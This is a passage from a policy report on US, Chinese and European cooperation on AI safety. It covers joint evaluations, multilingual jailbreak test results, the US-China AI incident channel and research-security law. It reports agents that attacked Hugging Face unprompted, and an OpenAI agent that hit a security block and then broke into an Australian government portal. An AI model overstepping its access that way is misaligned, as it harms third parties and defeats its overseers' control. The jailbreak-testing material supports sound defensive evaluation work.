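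## Joint scientific work so far

Most joint work between the regions consists of reviewing evidence, agreeing on research priorities and issuing warnings. Joint experiments are rarer, and the main series comes from a network of government institutes that includes Britain, the EU and the United States but not China.

### Reviewing the evidence together

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments including China's asked for a shared scientific account of the risks from advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February.

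More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts but had no vote on the text. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had final responsibility. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is quicker and stops a government from deleting an awkward finding, but it also means that no government has formally accepted the conclusions.

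The second edition's list of nominators includes China, the EU, France, Germany and the UK, but not the United States. The United States had nominated an expert for the first edition, in January 2025, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

American researchers and companies took part anyway. At least ten of the 33 writers work at American universities or think tanks, and the reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Europeans held many of the leading roles. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, works at the French computing institute Inria, and all three chapter leads are at European organisations. AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

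China's part was smaller. Its government nominated a panel member, Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng was one of the writers, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the report was Chinese, although it has a section on open-weight models, many of which come from China.

Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Both worked on it, but the claim is plausible if size means the number of people and countries involved. However, the writers assessed other people's research and ran no experiments of their own.

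The United Nations has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from one country. The Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most European countries voted in favour. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

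The UN panel must produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its first was due for a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Partly to complement the panel's work, Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright from their own and concentrated on risks from the most capable models.

The UN process gives far more countries a say in who assesses AI, but its nationality cap limits the United States, which has the most frontier researchers, to a twentieth of the members. Bengio's report is likely to be more useful to a laboratory deciding how to test a model for deception.

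### Agreeing on what to study

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, goes further by setting out what researchers should work on next. It came from a conference that Singapore hosted that April for more than 100 people from 11 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so all three regions were represented.

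A committee that included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang prepared a draft that built on the first *International AI Safety Report*. The participants commented on it, and the committee revised it to keep the points on which they broadly agreed. The agenda has three parts:

- **Assessment** means measuring how dangerous a system is, through tests, audits and forecasts, and making those measurements comparable.
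- **Development** means building systems that behave as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system to produce it and verify that it does.
- **Control** means watching systems once they are in use, stepping in when something goes wrong, and making society better able to withstand failures.

The committee also pointed out that competing aircraft makers share safety information because an accident hurts them all. It suggested that AI rivals look for similar common interests, an argument similar to that of Bucknall and colleagues.

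The Consensus assigned no tasks and provided no funding, and its categories are broad enough to fit almost any paper on AI safety, so it is hard to credit any particular study to it. Its clearest connection with joint experiments is through Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, two Singaporean officials who helped to write it and also worked on the multilingual tests that the network of institutes had begun a few months earlier.

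### Warnings from scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and former officials, mainly from China, the United States and Canada. They are a form of Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without officially representing their governments. Each of the first four meetings ended with a statement.

In October 2023, the scientists meeting at Ditchley Park in England asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and asked governments to require registration of the most capable models. EU law now requires developers to notify the Commission of such models, but negotiators were already working on that law when the scientists met.

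The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines": AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyber-attacks on their own, or deceive their developers. In Venice that September, the participants asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, for developers to prove that their systems were safe, and for independent research into verification.

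At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants again called for safety assurances from developers and for red lines that other countries could verify. They also wanted investment in systems that are safe by design. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the earlier statements mostly described future dangers, whereas the Shanghai statement warned that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan signed it, as did researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

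Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework came out within days of the fourth meeting. Its red lines cover several of the dangers on the Beijing list, so the dialogues may well have influenced it. But Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, likens it to the safety frameworks of companies elsewhere, so the dialogues were not the only possible influence.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in the red lines. Agents carried it out without anyone telling them to, which comes close to the kind of cyber-attack on the Beijing list. It is debatable whether the damage was serious enough to count, and under the statement, nobody was responsible for deciding and there was no consequence for crossing a line.

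### The network of testing institutes

The institutes' network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

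The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024, when the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They ran one model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to compare how differences in method affected the results. The second test, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, and the United States did not take part.

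*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercises by November 2026. The American and British members have since evaluated Kimi K3 together, but that was not a project of the whole network.

### Testing two models in ten languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Korean. In the multilingual tests of February 2025, the institutes sought a common way to check for this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the network's members except the United States.

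Singapore led the work. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, and 699 prompts in English. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models could tell them from harmful ones.

The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though a few languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models and used a third model to label each answer as acceptable or not and record any refusals. Staff at the institutes labelled the answers again, with each institute taking one to three languages. Where the two labels differed, the human label counted.

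Human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all stayed within about 10–15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

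Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, because the same model weights can give different answers on different hardware or software. Singapore repeated the English and Japanese tests and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run.

Scoring caused more trouble. In six languages, people and the AI judge disagreed on more than 5% of the answers:

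| Language | Answers on which the person and the AI judge disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

For Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so with the AI judge alone they could not have said with confidence how far safeguards in Japanese lagged behind those in English.

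The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised caution but explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

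The human labels also have problems. Each language had only a few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and different teams labelled different languages. The high figure for Japanese could mean that the judge was bad at Japanese or that the Japanese reviewers were stricter. If two institutes labelled the same answers, it would help separate these explanations. Vij and colleagues recommend more cross-checking and blind review.

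Translation changed what some of the prompts tested. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests written to be malicious were no longer malicious in that setting. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. However, more adaptation makes it harder to compare results across languages.

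Small samples add to the uncertainty. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. One model's English score was about 8% below its score in the best other language, and the other's was 14% below. With 148 prompts and one run per language, chance alone will sometimes produce a nine-point gap between two languages, and comparing English with the best of several others makes a gap even more likely. The 14% difference is harder to attribute to chance, but a second run would have been an easy check.

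Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current safeguards. The findings about method are still more useful, because anyone who uses one AI model to grade another needs to know how often people would disagree with the grader in the language being tested. An institute working only in English would not have found this out.

### From languages to agents

The third exercise applied the same approach to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others as judges. Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

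Human reviewers in the fraud and leaks strand could consult the AI judges' verdicts while making their own. This saves time, but seeing a verdict may incline reviewers to agree with it, so the measured rate of disagreement between reviewers and AI judges is probably too low. The automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues examined who did what in all three exercises, separating control over a test's design from control over the computing and model access needed to run it. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the published reports credit the lead institute with running them. There is also no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. The reports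 do not show whether the Kenyan or Canadian institute wanted a larger role.

This division was efficient because Singapore could run every language on one platform with the same settings. But it lost much of the benefit of replication, since Japan's and Australia's repeat runs, though a useful safeguard, covered only two of the ten languages.

The network has since begun writing guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guide for outside evaluators, completed around its Seoul meeting in July. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out a model's best performance, and how to keep settings and scoring comparable between tests. The members plan to work on agents next. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous datasets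 and details of successful jailbreaks.

### Why China is not a member

Timing is part of the reason. The network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed in Seoul in May 2024. When the network launched that November, China had not yet named a counterpart to the other institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which now claims that role, began three months later and has no testing staff of its own.

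China's absence probably has more to do with politics than with a lack of testers, since Canada and Kenya took part without running models. The American member looks for malicious behaviour in foreign models, so it and a Chinese state body would be uncomfortable partners for each other.

Officially, China also favours a different forum, the UN. The action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai supports shared testing platforms and mutually recognised safety tests, but would put the UN at the centre of AI governance. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, also proposed a UN-centred system, with shared evaluation tools, early warnings and emergency procedures. Its report, led by Zeng Yi and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, criticised cross-border testing for involving only a few countries, according to AI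 Safety in China.

China and other countries would still differ over what to test, whatever the forum. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar techniques, but that foreign ones concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check compliance with domestic laws and values. A joint exercise would have to leave out the compliance tests or run them separately.

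Because China is not a member, the network ran its tests in Mandarin and Cantonese without an institute from the country where most speakers of both languages live. An institute in Guangzhou could have judged the Cantonese answers by local standards. Comparing its labels with Canada's would have shown how much the result depends on the reviewer's country.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

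China has meanwhile founded its own organisation for AI cooperation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37. The United States, Britain and the large EU countries were not among them.

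The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization appears to have no research function. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its objectives, so members could add testing later. Common standards would help safety researchers if they covered subjects such as incident reports, but nothing that specific has emerged.

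KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Other Chinese projects announced at the same conference also aim mainly to spread the use of AI. They include 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a set of "application cooperation centres". Colville's *AI Under Heaven—01*, published by ASPI, describes an existing centre of this kind in Malaysia as a showcase for Chinese products and standards and a base for lobbying. Many members need access to affordable AI more urgently than research on losing control of it.

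### How much joint research each has produced

Ordinary co-authored papers far outnumber these bodies' publications. Among the organised efforts, the network of institutes has done the most joint research, because only it has produced new experimental data.

| Rank | Effort | What it has produced | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network of institutes | Three joint tests and a guide to method | China, and the United States from the third test |
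| 2 | *International AI Safety Report* | Two reviews of existing research | US government backing for the second edition, and Chinese companies as reviewers |
| 3 | Singapore Consensus | A research agenda | No region |
| 4 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four statements with demands | No region, though Europeans have a smaller part |
| 5 | World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement | The United States, Britain and the large EU countries |

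The UN panel is hard to assess because it is so new. Its job is to review research, not carry it out, so at best it could match the *International AI Safety Report*.

Chinese and American scientists have worked together on reviews, agendas and statements, but the only joint experiments in the table did not include China. Technical obstacles do not explain its absence, at least from the multilingual tests, because both models had open weights and Singapore published the prompts and its testing software. A Chinese laboratory could run the same tests now and compare its labels with the participants' without joining the network.

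## Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risks in 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to do research together or follow common rules.

### From Geneva to Washington

After a summit in San Francisco in 2023, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement covers only the final decision, so a president could still act on a false warning from an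 AI system.

Officials did not meet again for about two years. In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, where, according to Tsinghua CISS, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. The plan then had few details, and The Straits Times described it as discussed but not formalised (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The dialogue was the countries' first on AI under Trump but not their first overall, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first.

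Days later, Xi visited Washington, and both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House added that the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CCTV reported the same forum, November date and incident channel, but called it an AI dialogue and treated "super intelligence" as Trump's term. Trump later said that Xi liked the term too. But when the two met again in November, Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence, according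 to the Chinese account.

The White House uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so its "SI incidents" presumably include break-ins by today's agents. Researchers normally use the term for a system far more capable than people. No such system has caused an incident, so the phrase, read literally, would cover nothing that has happened so far. A written definition would make clear which incidents are included.

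The governments also differ over what the dialogue is for. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The White House described an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's version leaves more room for joint action, although neither government has said what that would involve.

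### The November meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the most specific account so far of what Washington wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

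Much testing software is already public, so an exchange of practices would be most useful if officials shared what published tools don't contain, such as which test results would alarm them and how they would respond.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's summary of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

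The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). HuffPost Greece reported that when NBC asked him what he meant by guardrails on a minimal basis, he replied that the two leaders had not gone into definitions. He had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen gathering.

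The leaders therefore discussed AI by the November deadline, but it is unclear whether their officials held a separate round. No agenda, list of participants or joint document from such a round appears to be public. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

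| Subject | Who announced it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both presidents, November 2024 | How far AI may influence the decision |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, September 2026 | Whether officials met in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
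| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, November 2026 | Whether any exchange has taken place |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, November 2026 | Which decisions it covers |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, November 2026 | Everything beyond the name |

### Human control of military AI

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

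The details of a promise to keep people involved matter because those people can still be misled. CCTV cites a CNN report that American forces prepared an armed boarding of a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. People were involved at every stage, but an officer discovered the error only just before the operation. A rule requiring an officer to check AI-generated intelligence against another source would address the problem more directly than a promise of human involvement.

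Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions people must make.

### What an incident channel needs

Commentators have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, an encrypted telegraph link between leaders that opened in August 1963. Those leaders could be expected to know about a missile launch or a troop movement, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company, and the government may be among the last to hear of it.

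Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. This implies that neither has an adequate system yet. China can build on the incident reporting its AI regulations already require, but those rules might not cover an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model.

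In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting health data ran into a security block, broke into a government data portal in Australia and obtained internal files. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, CCTV reports. A strict reporting duty could have removed the delay between August and September, but only better monitoring would have shortened the delay between June and August.

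The governments also need a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, but they have not published one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what a notification would contain. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital.

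The 2026 attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's. The Australian intrusion that year might meet neither, because it happened in a third country and caused no comparable damage. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but companies and governments would have to disclose more about their systems. With a high threshold, officials might have to use the channel for the first time during a crisis.

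Triolo thinks each side would also need dedicated technical staff to understand the reports, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. The American centre, CAISI, has testers but is small and losing staff, while China's AI safety association has no staff of its own. Neither government has named a team for the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also recommends designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish the other's intentions before it reacts.

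Both sides need to protect the reports they receive, because some describe unrepaired flaws that intelligence services could exploit. The two countries have published no rules for handling this information. Triolo believes the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how they handle the reports.

The channel may already be open in some form. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said after the September summit that he understood it was running. But in November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it, so Rudd's second-hand account is weak evidence that officials could use the channel in an emergency.

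### Why earlier arrangements failed

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat at the research group GovAI, reviewed earlier agreements with China for ChinaTalk in September 2026. Kimmel found that talks often stopped because of unrelated disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues.

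Xinhua reported that the September AI discussion was part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and a breakdown could interrupt the AI dialogue too. The link to trade also has an advantage, because it gives Bessent and He other reasons to keep meeting.

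Crisis lines can also fail during a crisis. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart through the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. American officials had a similar experience in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

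Sun argues that the two countries need not trust each other to run an incident channel, as long as both recognise a shared vulnerability. The balloon dispute suggests that this may not be enough, because a government may refuse to answer for political reasons. A written alert would be more robust than a telephone call, because the recipient could learn from it which systems an agent had attacked, even without replying.

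Other agreements have failed because neither side could enforce them. In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets intended to help their companies compete. Each would have had to accept the other's judgement about intent, and the pledge did not last. A promise of "joint guardrails" could fail for the same reason. An incident report is easier to check, at least when the victim has its own records of the intrusion.

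Kimmel also polled people who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and a separate group involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 possible subjects for their value and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both generally thought cooperation valuable, but the former negotiators thought meaningful progress more likely than not on only two subjects: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software.

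The unofficial group was more optimistic than the negotiators about nearly every subject. Its members may have too little experience of failed official negotiations, and the negotiators may be too quick to expect another failure. When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, the top subjects included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from non-state groups. She suggests starting with a working group that exchanges information that carries little risk to share.

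### A common vocabulary, and doubts about going further

In September 2026 Liu Chong put forward a Chinese proposal for China and the United States to develop a common vocabulary for AI risks. Kimmel's analysis shows why this would be useful. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he could mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreign threats.

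The vocabulary for an incident channel could be short. The two governments would need to agree on whether "loss of control" includes an agent that breaks into another company's computers while pursuing a task its developer set. Otherwise, one government could consider the Hugging Face attack reportable while the other treated it as an ordinary security failure.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the countries can go much further. He argued in remarks reported by VOA that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. But he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

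McGuire's doubts apply more strongly to shared rules or joint research than to a shared vocabulary, which would not require either country to slow down or reveal how its models work. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, takes a similar view of American policy in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), where he argues that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

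### Europe's place in the talks

The dialogue and the incident channel are bilateral, and published accounts describe no role for any European government in either. If an American AI agent attacked a hospital in Lyon, nothing announced so far would require the United States or China to tell the French government.

EU law requires companies to report serious incidents, a duty that the channel between Washington and Beijing lacks. The EU's AI Office could help the two governments work out what a useful report contains. It could also learn of some incidents before either government does, but it would need its own arrangements with them to send or receive warnings.

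## Laws and government restrictions on joint research

Suppose a university group in California, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and a research group in Paris want to find out when frontier models deceive their users. They could study Kimi K3, whose weights all three can download, or a closed American model such as Anthropic's Fable 5. No general law in the United States, China or the EU forbids this collaboration, but various laws restrict the people, money, models, chips and data it would need. Universities also avoid some things the law allows.

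### Recruiting

US export rules, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. This is called a deemed export. The rule is meant to stop sensitive knowledge from leaving with the people who learn it. For example, if a Californian university hires a Chinese postdoctoral researcher, it needs a licence before showing them any technology that would need a licence to go to China. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

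Most of the project would be exempt from the rule as fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. The policy goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. Kimi K3's weights fall outside the export rules because they are already public.

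The exemption covers the results of the research, but not everything used to produce them. If Anthropic lent the group unpublished weights, the export rules would still apply to those weights, even if the group published every result. The group could also lose the exemption by promising secrecy. A sponsor may check a draft for proprietary information it supplied, but it may not decide which findings the group publishes. Companies usually want some control over what outsiders reveal, so research that requires the closest access to a closed model is the hardest to fit within the exemption.

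A Chinese researcher who wants to join an American group also needs a visa. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, to keep American technology from the Chinese military. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The government does not publish a list of the institutions, so the group cannot be sure in advance whether its candidate will be allowed into the country, and may choose someone else.

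European export law has no equivalent of the deemed export. In its own office, the Paris group could show a Chinese colleague technology that it would need a licence to send to Shanghai. But France designates some sensitive laboratories as restricted zones, where foreign researchers need official approval before they start work. Britain requires many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain a security certificate.

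### Funding

The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The American side wanted to keep scientific contacts without helping China in strategic fields. The agreement covers government agencies, so American, Chinese and European researchers don't need it to work together, but an American agency could not easily use it to sponsor a joint AGI safety project.

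Applicants for US federal research grants must disclose foreign funding and appointments, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. Both rules are meant to expose or prevent hidden obligations to foreign governments. Neither forbids grant holders from writing papers with researchers in China.

Many scientists are more cautious than these rules require. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, and the survey covered all of science, so it is only a rough guide to AI. The survey also followed several years of prosecutions of academics over their links with China, which probably caused more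 fear than the funding rules alone would have.

Congress has considered further restrictions. In 2025 the House of Representatives added a provision to the annual defence bill that would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions. Congress dropped it from the final law that December. A separate bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in January 2025, would prohibit Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

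The EU's member states adopted a recommendation on research security in May 2024. It asks universities and funders to assess the risks of a partnership before agreeing to it, to prevent foreign interference and unwanted transfers of knowledge. The recommendation isn't binding, and a university in Paris could assess the risks of working with a laboratory in Shanghai and still decide to go ahead.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has firmer limits. It bars organisations in China from its "innovation actions", the projects closest to commercial use, and the 2026–27 programme also excludes them from many calls on AI and other sensitive technologies. The EU set these limits to protect its technology and economic security. The three groups would probably have to fund the Shanghai part separately, most likely with Chinese state money, because independent safety groups in China have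 so little funding.

### Access to a closed model

If the groups chose Fable 5, they would depend on the American government as well as on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

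The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the technique it had been shown amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the directive gave no details that outsiders could use to check its account.

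The suspension lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities check its frontier models for weaknesses before release.

There is no public evidence that the suspension prevented an attack, but it interrupted access for people who might have helped to fix the problem. Britain's AISI, for example, had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Read literally, the directive shut out AISI's non-American staff, so they could not have checked whether a repair worked. In the imagined project, the French researchers and the Chinese postdoc would have lost access to Fable because of the order itself. Their American colleagues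 would have lost it because of how Anthropic had to comply.

The groups could not plan around such an order, because no general rule sets out when the government may issue one for a model, yet it can act against a single model within hours. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the government never enforced it. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

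### The copying dispute

Companies also impose their own limits. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate. OpenAI has blocked API access from China since 2024. The companies cite security risks and the danger of distillation.

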